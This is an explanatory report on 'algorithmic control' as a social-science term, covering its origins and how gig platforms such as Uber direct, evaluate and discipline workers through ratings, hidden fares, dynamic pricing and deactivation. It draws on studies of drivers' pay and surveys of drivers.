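# Algorithmic Control: The Academic Term for Governing People and Society by Automated Systems

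## What "algorithmic control" means and where the phrase came from

Algorithmic control is a social science term for steering what people do using software that collects data about them, evaluates them and acts on the results. Sociologists and management scholars mostly apply it to work, where employers and online platforms use software to manage workers. Critical theorists and scholars of government apply it more widely, to states and companies that use software to sort and steer citizens, customers or whole populations.

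A food courier opens an app, and after a few minutes the screen shows a pick-up address, a fee and a countdown of perhaps half a minute. If the courier accepts, the app sets a delivery time and tracks the phone's position along the route. If the countdown runs out, the job goes to somebody else and the app records a refusal. It also records late deliveries and poor customer ratings. A courier with a bad record may see fewer good jobs or lose access to the account, all without hearing from a manager.

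When a parent claims childcare benefit, the agency's software might compare the claim with data the state already holds, such as income, address and earlier claims, and compute a fraud risk score. A high score would put the file on an investigator's list, and payments might stop during the investigation. The parent might not know about the score and notice only that the money has not come. Ranchordás (2024), a legal scholar at Tilburg University, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in a chapter on automated decision-making.

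### Algorithms and opacity

In this report, an algorithm is a programmed procedure that turns input data into an output such as a score, a ranking, a price or an instruction. Scholars do not agree on a much narrower definition, as the introductory essay *Algorithms and Automation* notes. *Algorithms at Work*, a review of workplace research by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), uses the term for procedures that tend to be more encompassing, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than earlier technology. *Algorithmic governance*, a survey article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, instead requires the procedure to be particularly complex, but notes that complexity depends on the context. It also counts procedures that run on small amounts of data and never learn or adapt.

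Algorithmic control does not require artificial intelligence. Suppose a platform closes the account of any courier whose average rating falls below 4.6 stars. The rule takes one line of code and involves no machine learning, yet it can take away a courier's income. A simple system like this may control people more tightly than a sophisticated one.

An algorithmic system includes more than its code. German Bender, an analyst at the Swedish think tank Arena, makes this point to trade unionists in Social Europe's *Algorithmic control* (2021), drawing on the anthropologist Nick Seaver. Laws, the organisation that runs the software and the habits of the people who use it also shape the results. In the courier's case, the system includes the customers who give star ratings and the contract that lets the platform close an account.

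Opacity means that the people affected by a system cannot see or understand how it reaches its outputs. Bender gives several reasons for this. Companies own the code and keep it private, and few people have the skills to read it. The code also usually sits inside larger systems, so even a skilled reader with full access may struggle to trace a particular result.

Human decisions can be opaque too, though, and software sometimes makes them less so. An official who privately distrusts a certain kind of claimant leaves no formula for anyone to dispute, whereas an agency that scores claimants has to write its assumptions down. *Algorithmic governance* cites public controversies in Austria and Poland over systems that scored the unemployed, and suggests that putting social norms into code can reveal hidden ones. This helps only if the agency discloses the code, and disclosure does not make an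 unfair rule fair.

### Three older meanings of "control"

The scholarly phrase "algorithmic control" draws on ideas of control from cybernetics, management studies and sociology, which are more technical than the everyday sense of orders or force. Many disagreements about algorithmic control come from people having different ideas of control in mind.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener launched it with a book of that name in 1948. Control here means feedback, in which a system measures something, compares it with a target, corrects the difference and measures again. If *r* is the target and *y* the measurement, the error is *e* = *r* − *y*. A simple controller applies a correction *u* = *K* × *e*, where the constant *K* sets the strength of the correction. A thermostat, which *Algorithms and Automation*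 traces to the seventeenth-century inventor Cornelius Drebbel, is simpler still and only turns the heat on when the room is too cold.

This kind of control can also apply to people instead of a room. The geographer Stephen Graham's *Software-Sorted Geographies* (2005) describes a toll road on the I-15 highway in San Diego where the price changes in real time. Software estimates the toll that will put off just enough drivers to keep traffic flowing freely, however bad the congestion on the public road alongside. Anyone may pay and stay, so the operator has very little control over any one driver, but it can control the flow of cars quite precisely.

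Management scholars use "organisational control" to mean any attempt to bring individuals' behaviour into line with an organisation's objectives. An employer who hires someone for eight hours still has to get them to put in effort during that time. Labour process theory, a Marxist-influenced school, studies how employers do this and how workers resist. One of its standard texts, Richard Edwards's *Contested Terrain* (1979), divides control into direction (specifying tasks and their order, timing and accuracy), evaluation (checking the work and identifying who falls short) and discipline (rewarding and punishing people so that they comply).

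Kellogg and colleagues build on Edwards. They distinguish normative control, which tries to win workers' hearts and minds, from rational control, which appeals to their self-interest, and treat algorithmic control as a new kind of rational control. The older kinds are technical control, built into machinery such as an assembly line, and bureaucratic control, which works through written rules, roles and procedures. The courier's app has elements of both, with a countdown that sets a pace much as a conveyor belt does and a ratings threshold that resembles a company policy. Under any of these forms of control, workers, unlike a heated room, can work out how the controller operates and push back.

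Social control is the broadest of the older ideas. The American sociologist Edward Ross used the phrase as the title of a 1901 book, and it referred to all the ways a society gets its members to keep to its norms, from gossip and schooling to the police. Later writers focused more on surveillance. The French philosopher Michel Foucault took as his model the Panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching, and so behave as if he always were. In *Technologically Coded Authority*, the sociologist Aneesh (2002) applied the comparison to offices, where software logs keystrokes and web browsing, and managers can inspect the logs later even if they never do.

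The three ideas differ on whether control must be intentional. A thermostat has a target that somebody set, and an employer has objectives, but social control can happen without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic governance* includes unintended ordering, whereas the legal scholar Karen Yeung defines regulation as an intentional attempt to manage risk or change behaviour for a goal fixed in advance. Credit scores show why the definition matters. Research cited in the survey article suggests that scoring can harden class divisions, often to the disadvantage of the poor, even if lenders did not set out to do that. If control must be intentional, this is a harmful side effect. A looser definition would count it as control, but the term would then no longer imply that someone is exercising it.

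### Two senses and four questions

In its workplace sense, algorithmic control is the use of algorithms by an employer or platform to direct, evaluate and discipline workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, collects several definitions from earlier research, including the automation of managerial practices and the use of algorithms to guide workers as human managers would. It also notes that many authors use the phrase interchangeably with "algorithmic management", which strictly covers more of a manager's job than control alone.

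In its societal sense, algorithmic control is the ordering of citizens, users or populations through automated data collection, classification and decision-making. The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025) lists policing, welfare, border control and resource allocation among the functions for which governments now use such systems. Private companies use similar systems. An early example from Graham is the Privium scheme at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which let premium business travellers bypass the ordinary border queue after a biometric scan. The geographers Dodge and Kitchin (2005) argued that the identification codes organisations attach to people make it possible to sort, profile and regulate them.

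It helps to ask in every case who controls whom, by what means and to what end. For the courier, the answers are fairly clear. The platform controls couriers through job offers, deadlines, ratings and the threat of closing their accounts, in order to get food delivered quickly and cheaply. But customers do part of the evaluating, and the platform may insist that couriers are independent businesses it does not control.

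The claimant's case is less clear. The agency runs the system, but a contractor may have built the model and a caseworker may sign the decision. The agency uses a score and an investigation for the stated purpose of stopping fraud, and it may not want this particular parent to do anything differently. The software classifies the parent more than it influences their behavior, which fits an older meaning of "control", a word that comes from a medieval French term for checking an account against a duplicate roll. If parents who have heard about the investigations stop claiming money they are owed, the system has influenced their behavior too, whether or not anybody wanted that.

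Two other uses of similar words are largely unrelated to this one. Engineers use "control algorithms", and sometimes "algorithmic control", for the programs that hold an aircraft at its altitude or a chemical reactor at its temperature. These programs rely on a feedback loop, as the toll road does, but they regulate a machine or a physical process rather than people's conduct. In AI safety research, "AI control" means the measures people use to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it works against them, such as monitoring its actions and limiting its access. In that case, people are controlling the software rather than using it to control other people.

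### How the phrase spread

No single author can safely be credited with coining "algorithmic control". The idea was circulating by the early 2000s, mostly under other names. Many who wrote about it followed the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, whose short 1990 essay described a "society of control" that regulates people by continuous adjustment instead of confining them in institutions. Gilbert and Goffey, in *Control Societies*, count the essay among his most widely cited pieces. The media theorist Alexander Galloway, who had read Deleuze, wrote of "informatic control" in *Playing the code* (2004). His example was the computer game *Civilization*, which players win by learning the program's rules until they become second nature.

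Aneesh interviewed programmers and executives at about twenty firms in the United States and India in 1999 and 2000, and used the term "algocracy", or rule by code, for what he found. Graham, who came to the subject through cities, used "software-sorting" for code that allocates access to services and places automatically, continuously and with almost no delay. He cautioned that people nearly always find ways across the boundaries such systems create. Several phrases beginning with "algorithmic" followed. The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns wrote of *gouvernance algorithmique* in 2009, and the American publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted "algorithmic regulation" in 2013. By then, "algorithmic control" was an obvious phrase to use.

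The change after 2015 came from the study of work. Uber and similar companies had put large numbers of people under the direction of an app, and researchers interviewed them. *Recalibrating Labour Process Theory for Algorithmic HRM*, a review of 250 publications on gig work from 2010 to 2025, finds rapid growth since 2016, with control as a recurring theme. The review counts research on gig work, not uses of the phrase, but the phrase spread with the research. In 2019 the sociologist Kathleen Griesbach and her colleagues used it in the title of an article on food delivery. Research on the control of society also continued. Erwin (2015), for example, applied Deleuze to surveillance software in *Living by Algorithm*.

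The 2020 review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin made the phrase standard in management studies. According to Bender, they analysed more than 1,100 peer-reviewed articles published since 2005. They found that most research on algorithms at work had appeared outside management journals, and that management research had focused on efficiency and innovation. Their article brought this outside work into one of the field's main journals, the *Academy of Management Annals*, and connected "algorithmic control" to the theory of control that Edwards had set out forty years earlier.

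Other writers took it up quickly. Bender was recommending the review to trade unions by February 2021. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), a study of couriers in China, uses the review's scheme to summarise how algorithms shape control at work. Reviews devoted to the phrase followed, such as *Algorithmic control in work organization via digital platforms*, and Singh and Khan's *Algorithmic Control, Precarity, and Global Disparities* (2026) maps gig-economy research under the same heading. Some authors now apply the phrase to practices older than delivery apps. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a case study of call-centre software, uses it for practices that researchers had been documenting for more than two decades.

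No comparable text has consolidated the societal sense. *Rise of the algopticon* (2026) is about the "automating" of control in everyday life, but its title refers to algorithmic governance and surveillance capitalism, and it coins the term "algopticon."

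## How algorithms direct, evaluate and discipline workers

Edwards called the workplace "contested terrain" because he saw control as a continuing struggle in which workers find ways around each new method and employers then look for a better one. Kellogg and colleagues treat algorithms as the latest stage of this struggle and use his categories of direction, evaluation and discipline to analyze them.

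### The assembly line and the rulebook

In small nineteenth-century firms, the owner or a foreman gave orders in person, which Edwards called simple control. This worked poorly in large companies because workers resisted arbitrary personal commands, so employers experimented with other methods. Some tried Taylorism, which planned a worker's every movement in advance, but the assembly line was more successful. A review of Edwards's book in Science for the People describes Taylorism as one of the less successful attempts.

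A moving assembly line directs workers by bringing them one part at a time, in a fixed order and at a fixed speed. Employers evaluate the work by counting finished pieces and mistakes and timing absences from the station. They discipline workers with the threat that job seekers outside the gate can replace anyone unwilling to keep up. The line also made it harder to wander off and chat. A worker on it became, in Edwards's words, "nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". Workers grew bored and alienated, and the resistance that followed cost employers a good deal.

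Bureaucratic control spread after the Second World War. Under this system, the company directs workers through job descriptions, rules, checklists and sometimes a script for talking to customers. A supervisor evaluates their work, often months later and with a fair amount of personal opinion. Those who comply get promotions, higher pay and more pleasant duties, while those who don't may lose their jobs under a written policy. Workers may feel trapped in what the sociologist Max Weber called an iron cage, but they can at least read the policy, and a supervisor can make an exception to it.

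Kellogg and colleagues treat both as ideal types that employers mix in practice. For example, a call centre uses both when it routes calls to its staff automatically and makes them read from a script.

### Four properties of algorithms

Kellogg and colleagues argue that four properties of algorithmic technology let employers control workers in ways that assembly lines and rulebooks did not allow.

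Algorithms can draw on a much wider range of data. Trucking companies log a driver's speed, location, braking, idling time and drifts out of lane. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving one keystroke per driver per day was worth $100,000 a year, and saving one minute almost $15 million. Software can also track things that managers used to find hard to measure. A consulting firm might have told its staff to collaborate without having much idea whether they did, but programs now analyse the language in team chats.

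Algorithms can also change pay instantly. Factories that paid by the piece revised their rates every couple of months, and office pay scales changed much less often. A ride-hailing app can change its rate between one ride and the next, and for only one person.

The reviewers call a platform interactive when it takes in data from many parties at once and responds to them. Hotel managers, for example, once looked at budgets and efficiency targets. TripAdvisor now also gives them a steady stream of guest comments, which they use to check on their staff. Staff have to please guests and meet the hotel's own standards, even when the two conflict.

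Algorithms can be opaque because their code is secret or because few people can read it. Kellogg and colleagues add a reason that applies to machine learning, where a program finds patterns in data without explicit instructions. Even computer scientists may be unable to fully explain how it reached a result.

Another difference they describe is the removal of managers. A worker who is late because of a flooded road can explain this to a supervisor, but under a fully automated system there may be nobody to tell.

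These are all differences of degree. Call centres have a long history of monitoring workers, which suggests that some of the differences are smaller than they look. An algorithm also doesn't have to be opaque, since a company can publish the rating below which it closes accounts. The reviewers are right to be cautious and write mostly that algorithms "can be" more comprehensive or more opaque than older systems.

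### Direction: recommending and restricting

The review sorts employers' uses of algorithms into six mechanisms, which it calls the "6 Rs": two for directing workers, two for evaluating them and two for disciplining them.

Algorithmic recommending means making suggestions that steer workers towards the decision the employer prefers. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors by text message, used machine learning to work out which messages to answer first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than the word "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. After the software began moving such messages up the queue, the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

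The harm that Kellogg and colleagues associate with algorithmic recommendations arises mainly when workers cannot see the reasons for a suggestion and have to live with its consequences. Pachidi and colleagues studied a telecommunications company where a machine-learning model chose which customers the sales staff should approach. The staff earned part of their income from commission, the model's choices often conflicted with their own judgement, and nobody could show them the reasoning behind those choices. They pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

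Recommendations can also be biased. A model that learns from past decisions can pick up the prejudice in them. Police who follow its predictions to certain neighbourhoods will find more offences there because they are looking harder. Kellogg and colleagues concede that the research lacks counterfactuals, so it is unclear when the software does worse than the people who made these decisions before.

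Algorithmic restricting means showing workers only certain information and allowing only certain actions. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, loses its fee if freelancers and clients meet there and then do business elsewhere. So when someone typed a word such as "Skype", "phone" or "email" into the chat, an automatic warning reminded them that they had agreed to stay on the platform.

The harms here are a loss of voice and less secure work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where companies post very small tasks such as labelling a picture, the companies ("requesters") could rate workers, but workers could not rate requesters. Workers also could not easily talk to each other, because the site identified each of them by a string of letters and numbers. Workers cheated by a requester therefore had no way to warn others on the site, but workers reviewed requesters on a separate site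 called Turkopticon.

### Evaluation: recording and rating

Algorithmic recording means monitoring workers and reporting detailed data on what they do, often in real time. In one large warehouse, a handheld scanner recorded when workers were late and when they searched a bin that did not hold the right item. A program turned these events into a score and alerted a manager if a worker's score stayed low.

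Factories timed their workers too, so the objection to algorithmic recording must be about how far it now goes. Kellogg and colleagues worry about privacy, since some employers hand out wearable devices that reward staff for exercise and sleep. They also worry about mistakes, because employees can hardly correct data they don't know the company holds. And people who feel watched all the time begin to police themselves, like the inmates of the Panopticon.

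Algorithmic rating uses software to combine ratings and rankings into a measure of performance, or to predict future performance. One company combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients with data on budgets and deadlines to give each contractor a single "kharma" score. Contractors with high scores got better access to new projects. Another firm calculated which employees were likely to quit.

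The main harm of customer ratings is discrimination, because customers do much of the rating on platforms and studies have found that customers discriminate. American civil rights law applies when a manager marks down an employee because of race, but it is far from clear that the law applies when many passengers each take off a star for the same reason and the platform acts on the average. No one holds the customers accountable, and the platform can say that it needs the ratings to run its business.

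### Discipline: replacing and rewarding

Algorithmic replacing means removing underperforming workers quickly, or even automatically, and bringing in substitutes. Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who regularly submitted proposals but did not win projects. This rule is harsh because freelancers may lose bids for reasons unrelated to effort. At the time of the review, many online labour markets had about three times as many contractors as clients, so a platform could remove workers and still have enough.

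Platforms can discipline workers through the threat of replacement, as factories could when a crowd of job-seekers waited outside the gate. The crowd may now be spread across the world, and the platform needs no recruiter to let it in. This makes work precarious, but not equally for everyone. Workers with specialised skills may find more opportunities on platforms, as Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham noted in 2018, while those with fewer skills lose what bargaining power they had.

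Algorithmic rewarding means using software to give high performers more work, higher pay or promotions, interactively and often immediately. Some of these systems resemble games. One company ran a basketball-themed contest for its sales staff, in which a deal with a promising customer counted as a "layup" and a cold call as a "jump shot", and large screens around the office showed the contest's progress. On Mechanical Turk, rewards were unpredictable, like those of a slot machine. Most tasks paid the equivalent of one or two dollars an hour, but occasionally one paid ten or twenty, and workers had to decide whether to keep taking the poorly paid tasks or wait for a better one.

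Kellogg and colleagues link algorithmic rewards to frustration and stress, partly because platforms keep the rules secret to stop people from exploiting them. One online labour market replaced its star ratings, which freelancers understood, with a score whose workings it would not explain. Turning work into a game may also weaken people's ability to decide how much work is enough.

### A driver's shift

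In ride-hailing, all six mechanisms act on the same worker. Uber changes its rules often and varies them by city, so the date of any account matters. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), the fullest early account, Rosenblat and Stark read posts on five drivers' forums between December 2014 and September 2015 and interviewed seven drivers. People who post on forums may have more grievances than most, but the rules they discussed also applied to drivers who did not post.

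Uber starts recording information about a driver before she picks up her first passenger. She uploads a photograph of herself, and Uber's software compares it with the one on file. If her appearance has changed and the software can't match the two, a low-paid online worker makes the judgement. The anthropologist Mary Gray and computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe the case of a driver who had shaved off his beard. After that, the app tracks her location and records every trip she turns down or cancels.

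Wu's *The New Architecture of Control*, an article in a Georgetown law journal, describes how a platform assigns requests to drivers. When a request arrives, the platform first makes a pool of nearby drivers based on their location and estimated time to the pick-up. It then ranks them by factors such as proximity, traffic, predicted trip length, local supply and demand, and how they have responded to past requests, and makes the offer to drivers near the top.

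Uber also directed drivers by restricting what they knew when a ride request arrived. In 2015 the driver had about 15 seconds to accept and could see neither the destination nor the fare. "You're driving around blind," said a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, who might spend fifteen minutes driving to a passenger who wanted to go half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare that September was $5. Uber took a $1 "safe rides fee" and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20, before fuel. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that there is a good reason to hide the destination, since drivers could otherwise refuse to go to certain neighbourhoods.

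Uber loosened this in 2022, when it began showing many American drivers what a trip would pay and roughly where it would go before they accepted. But that same year, Uber and its rival Lyft separated what the driver earns from what the passenger pays, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American group that campaigns for workers. Many drivers now don't know the passenger's fare. In Britain, Uber removed the fare from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers about it.

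While a driver waits, the app might recommend a zone of surge pricing, where fares rise because requests outnumber drivers, and send a notification to draw her there. The surge may have ended by the time she arrives, and drivers in early studies complained that surges were erratic. During a trip, a feature called forward dispatch lined up the next passenger before the current one had got out. Drivers could pause it, but it came back on when they next logged in and accepted a ride.

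Then the passenger rates her. Wu cites a 2019 study by Ngai Keung Chan, according to which Uber averaged the ratings from a driver's last 500 rides and could send a warning or close the account if the average fell below a local minimum, such as 4.6 out of 5. Replacing an old five-star rating with a new one-star rating lowers the average by 4/500, or 0.008, so three such replacements would take a driver from 4.62 to below 4.6. Four-star ratings, which many passengers probably consider good, can also bring a driver below that minimum. If 201 of the 500 ratings are four stars and the rest are five, the average is 4.598.

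Good ratings also bring rewards. According to the same study, drivers needed a rating of 4.85 to reach the higher tiers of Uber's rewards programme. A driver with 76 four-star ratings out of 500, and five stars on the rest, falls just under that. Earlier, Uber had offered selected drivers an hourly guarantee, such as $22, and topped up their fares if they earned less. Drivers were formally free to turn down any trip, but to qualify for the guarantee they typically had to accept 90% of requests, finish a trip every hour, stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour and keep up a high rating. At $22 an hour, a driver who signs up for four hours is guaranteed $88, so if she makes $64 in fares, Uber owes her another $24. If she gets ten requests in that time, she can refuse one. Refusing a second takes her acceptance rate to 80%, and she loses the whole $24.

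Replacing means deactivation, the platforms' word for closing or suspending an account. In 2015, drivers risked deactivation for low ratings and for cancelling too many trips they had already accepted. In San Francisco that July, Uber wanted the cancellation rate to stay at about 5%. Because destinations were hidden, drivers could discover that a trip was unprofitable only when cancelling it would count against them. Fraud-detection software can also suspend an account, in some cases until a person reviews it. Nearly half of the deactivated workers in a 2025 Human Rights Watch study that Wu cites were later cleared of wrongdoing. So reviews do correct errors, but a driver may have no income from the platform in the meantime.

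In practice, the six mechanisms overlap. A single refused request goes into the driver's record, may affect her place in the next ranking and can cost her a bonus, and she may not know which of these happened. One British driver who got no offers for a while wondered "is it because I just rejected two just now?" and thought he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. A driver who believes there is a penalty behaves much as if there were one, whether or not the company confirms it.

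### What has happened to drivers' pay

That driver was speaking to the Oxford researchers Binns, Stein and colleagues for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), the most detailed study so far of how Uber's software affects pay. British law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, 258 drivers gave the researchers theirs, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. These data are better evidence than screenshots or forum posts because they come from Uber's own systems.

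Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

In the following year, drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before their costs, fell from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, which is how a British employment tribunal defined working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pick-up or carrying a passenger, and on that basis pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Judging by the two measures, paid time fell from about 60% of a driver's logged-in hours to about 53%, so most of the loss probably came from waiting. Uber doesn't pay for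 waiting, so it loses little by having too many drivers on the road.

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable, and the mean did stay at 25%. But the median driver was now giving up 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. These trips were offset in the mean by others on which Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues found that the more a passenger paid, the larger Uber's share and the less the driver earned per minute.

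Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Drivers whose hourly pay did not fall tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. The researchers found that neither hours worked nor years of experience explained whose pay rose or fell.

Their claim that pay became unpredictable has weaker support. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in another, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, while one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. But models trained on 2017 and 2019 scored about 0.83 for 2024, and they should have failed too if dynamic pricing had made drivers' old knowledge worthless. In February 2022, Uber changed what some of its data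 fields recorded, which may partly explain the low score for 2023.

The study also can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, as it acknowledges. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed at the time, and drivers who sign up with a workers' rights group may have fared worse than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

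American figures are rougher but point in a similar direction. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025) reports that average weekly earnings fell between 2023 and 2024 from $531 to $513 at Uber and from $370 to $318 at Lyft. Weekly earnings also fall when people drive fewer hours, so these figures are weak evidence about pay rates. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering some 50,000 trips. He found that the gap between fares and pay began to widen in 2019 and grew sharply after the 2022 change, according to the drivers' newsletter The Rideshare Guy, but three drivers is a tiny sample. Uber replied that it had kept 21% of each fare on average in the third quarter of 2025. The British data show that such an average can be correct while many drivers do much worse.

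Pay per trip has been rising recently, though. Gridwise, a company that sells data built on drivers' own trip records, reports in *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) that gross pay reached a record $15.78 a trip and bonus pay rose 18.2%. Its *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) found that passengers' prices rose by nearly 10% in 2025, and drivers' pay by less than half as much. American drivers thus seem to be getting more per trip but a smaller share of what passengers pay. Pay per trip also leaves out waiting time, which accounted for most of the harm to drivers' pay in Britain.

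Dynamic pricing fits awkwardly into the review's scheme. Kellogg and colleagues define rewarding as giving more to people who perform well. Under dynamic pricing, two equally good drivers can get different amounts for similar trips, and it isn't obvious that either is being rewarded. The practice more closely resembles restricting, since it works by withholding a number drivers would need in order to object.

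### Limits of the review

Kellogg and colleagues drew only on other people's studies, most from the 2010s, of warehouses, newsrooms, hospitals, courts, hotels and apps, and sorted the findings under headings. Their review shows the range of things employers have done with algorithms, but not how common or effective each one is. It is not evidence that a typical employer uses all six.

They also chose labour process theory, which looks for conflict, and they acknowledge that it leads them to highlight negative effects. They do report evidence on the other side. Some Uber drivers value the choices they make during a shift. Similar software also need not produce similar jobs, because much depends on the employer's decisions. CloudFactory offers small online tasks much like those on Mechanical Turk but organised them more like an assembly line, and its workers competed less with one another and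 could choose their hours more freely.

The largest gap in the review is normative control, meaning appeals to workers' emotions and beliefs, which the reviewers deliberately left to later research. They cover only rational control, here pay, penalties and the risk of losing work, though they note that games and the excitement of a price surge partly appeal to the emotions. Uber has used such appeals. It told drivers they could be their own boss, and when it wanted them to protest against regulation, it sent emails saying that state leaders needed to hear "from entrepreneurs like you". None of the seven drivers whom Rosenblat and Stark interviewed thought of themselves as entrepreneurs because of their work for Uber, and one called it "just like a side gig".

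## How management researchers define and measure algorithmic control

Kellogg and colleagues start from a conflict between employers and workers. Scholars of information systems, a business-school field that studies how organisations use computers, start from the more neutral idea of organisational control, which means aligning behaviour with an organisation's goals. A message suggesting that a driver offer passengers bottled water is control by this definition, and so is closing the driver's account. The definition doesn't imply that workers resent either one, so these researchers have asked workers whether they do, mostly in surveys.

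### Configuring, enacting and delivering controls

From the early 1990s, information systems research on control was almost entirely about people managing people, such as a project manager supervising programmers. Wiener, Cram and Benlian (2021), in *Algorithmic control and gig workers*, apply its theory to software. They use "algorithmic control" only for software that controls workers in a manager's place, not for software that helps a manager control them. Kellogg and colleagues use the term more broadly, and include the warehouse program that alerted a manager when a worker's score stayed low.

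Some management researchers divide control into three steps. Configuration is choosing the controls, enactment is putting them into effect, and delivery is communicating them to the worker. In a traditional workplace, a human manager does all three. Under algorithmic control, people may still choose the controls, but an algorithm enacts them and a device such as a phone delivers them.

*A New Era of Control* (Weber, Remus and Pregenzer, 2022) describes a case in which software and people handle different steps of control. Mjam, an Austrian food delivery platform, limits how many orders in a row a rider may decline. Someone at the company presumably chose the limit. Software counts the refusals, and after two, the rider's phone shows a notice to accept the next order immediately. If the rider declines that one too, the app deactivates the rider, who must contact a human dispatcher to continue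 working.

Wiener and colleagues expect machine learning to take over more of the configuration. A program could learn whether a limit of two refusals or four works better, but someone has to tell it whether the company cares more about fast deliveries or about keeping its riders. A rider who objects to the limit is therefore objecting to a decision that people made, even if software applied it.

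### Gatekeeping and guiding

Wiener and colleagues sort platform controls into two forms. One, gatekeeping, determines who may start or continue working for a company. Before Uber accepts a driver, its system requests documents such as proof of residence and vehicle insurance, checks the car against a list of requirements and runs a background check. Uber later began repeating the background checks, and in 2018 it invested in technology that can detect new criminal charges, such as drunk driving, as they appear.

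Guiding steers how people do the work, through passenger ratings, hourly guarantees and milder measures. Uber has told drivers that passengers give the best ratings to those who do things like open doors for them. It awards badges for being "neat and tidy", and its app shows drivers how many trips they have completed that week, how much they have earned and how long they have been online. Of the six mechanisms that Kellogg and colleagues list, replacing is the closest to gatekeeping, and guiding covers most of the others.

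The two forms overlap, as Wiener and colleagues acknowledge. A rating guides a driver who wants to do better, but she can also lose her account if her average falls below the local minimum. It is therefore hard to ask drivers about one form without making them think of the other.

### A survey of Uber drivers

Wiener and colleagues studied whether Uber drivers accept an app's right to direct them, since an app lacks the contract or position in a hierarchy that a supervisor's authority normally rests on. In their model, workers perceive a practice, judge whether it is legitimate (roughly, proper) and then react. They treated legitimacy as a combination of autonomy, fairness and privacy. To measure reactions, they asked drivers whether they intended to keep working for Uber and whether they used workarounds, such as switching the app off at traffic lights to avoid distant requests.

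They predicted that gatekeeping would lower legitimacy, because it is a constant threat and drivers know little about when and how the checks happen. They expected guiding to raise legitimacy, because it gives drivers clear and immediate feedback.

In April and May 2019, the survey company Qualtrics recruited people in the United States who drove for Uber at least once a week. The researchers discarded nine of the 630 completed questionnaires after checking for careless or inconsistent answers, leaving 621. Drivers rated most statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Nobody had yet written questions about algorithmic gatekeeping or guiding, so the researchers adapted questions about other kinds of control.

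Both predictions held. Drivers who perceived more gatekeeping tended to judge the controls less legitimate (−0.39), while those who perceived more guiding tended to judge them more legitimate (0.48). Drivers who judged the controls more legitimate were also more likely to intend to stay (0.58) and less likely to use workarounds (−0.55). These figures are standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations higher or lower one score tends to be when another is one standard deviation higher and the rest of the model stays fixed.

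These are strong associations for a survey. The two forms of control, guiding and gatekeeping, together with background factors such as age, income and job satisfaction, accounted for about 55% of the variation in legitimacy. Judging by the article's effect sizes, that figure would fall by nearly 20 percentage points without guiding and by about 14 without gatekeeping. Wiener and colleagues conclude that drivers do not see algorithmic control as a universally "bad thing". They advise Uber to scale back gatekeeping and disclose the exact criteria for automatic deactivation.

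Fairness and privacy made up nearly all of the legitimacy score. Autonomy added almost nothing, and the researchers kept it in the model for theoretical reasons. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Uber drivers consider guidance fair, but very weak evidence that they feel free under it.

Oddly, guiding also has two opposing links to workarounds. It goes with higher legitimacy, which goes with fewer workarounds, so its indirect effect should be roughly 0.48 × −0.55, or −0.27. But the direct link the researchers added was positive, meaning that at any given level of legitimacy, drivers who perceived more guidance reported more workarounds. Perhaps a driver who knows exactly how Uber calculates her acceptance rate also has a better idea of how to get around it.

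The researchers surveyed drivers only once, so the results can't prove that perceptions of control cause anything. Drivers who already liked Uber may have given kinder answers to every question, although the researchers adjusted for overall job satisfaction. When they swapped legitimacy and the reactions in the model, its errors rose by 30%, which is some evidence against the idea that drivers first decide to stay and then find reasons to approve. But this test didn't cover the link between control and legitimacy that the main finding depends on.

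Respondents had to be active drivers, so the survey excluded the people with the most reason to complain, those whose accounts Uber had closed. An earlier study of Uber, which Wiener and colleagues cite, found that almost half of new drivers stopped within a year. Those who remained in 2019 were probably more content than those who had left, so the survey's average approval score is probably too high. The effect on the difference between gatekeeping and guiding is less clear. The gatekeeping score also rests on only two questions, because the researchers dropped two others that measured it poorly.

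These drivers also answered before Uber separated their pay from passengers' fares, so their approval of its guidance may not extend to the pricing drivers now face.

### Two kinds of stress

Technostress is the stress of coping with technology. Researchers divide its causes into challenges, which people find demanding but motivating, and threats, which overload them or leave them uncertain. A target that a driver enjoys reaching is a challenge, while a check that might lead to him losing his account is more likely to be a threat.

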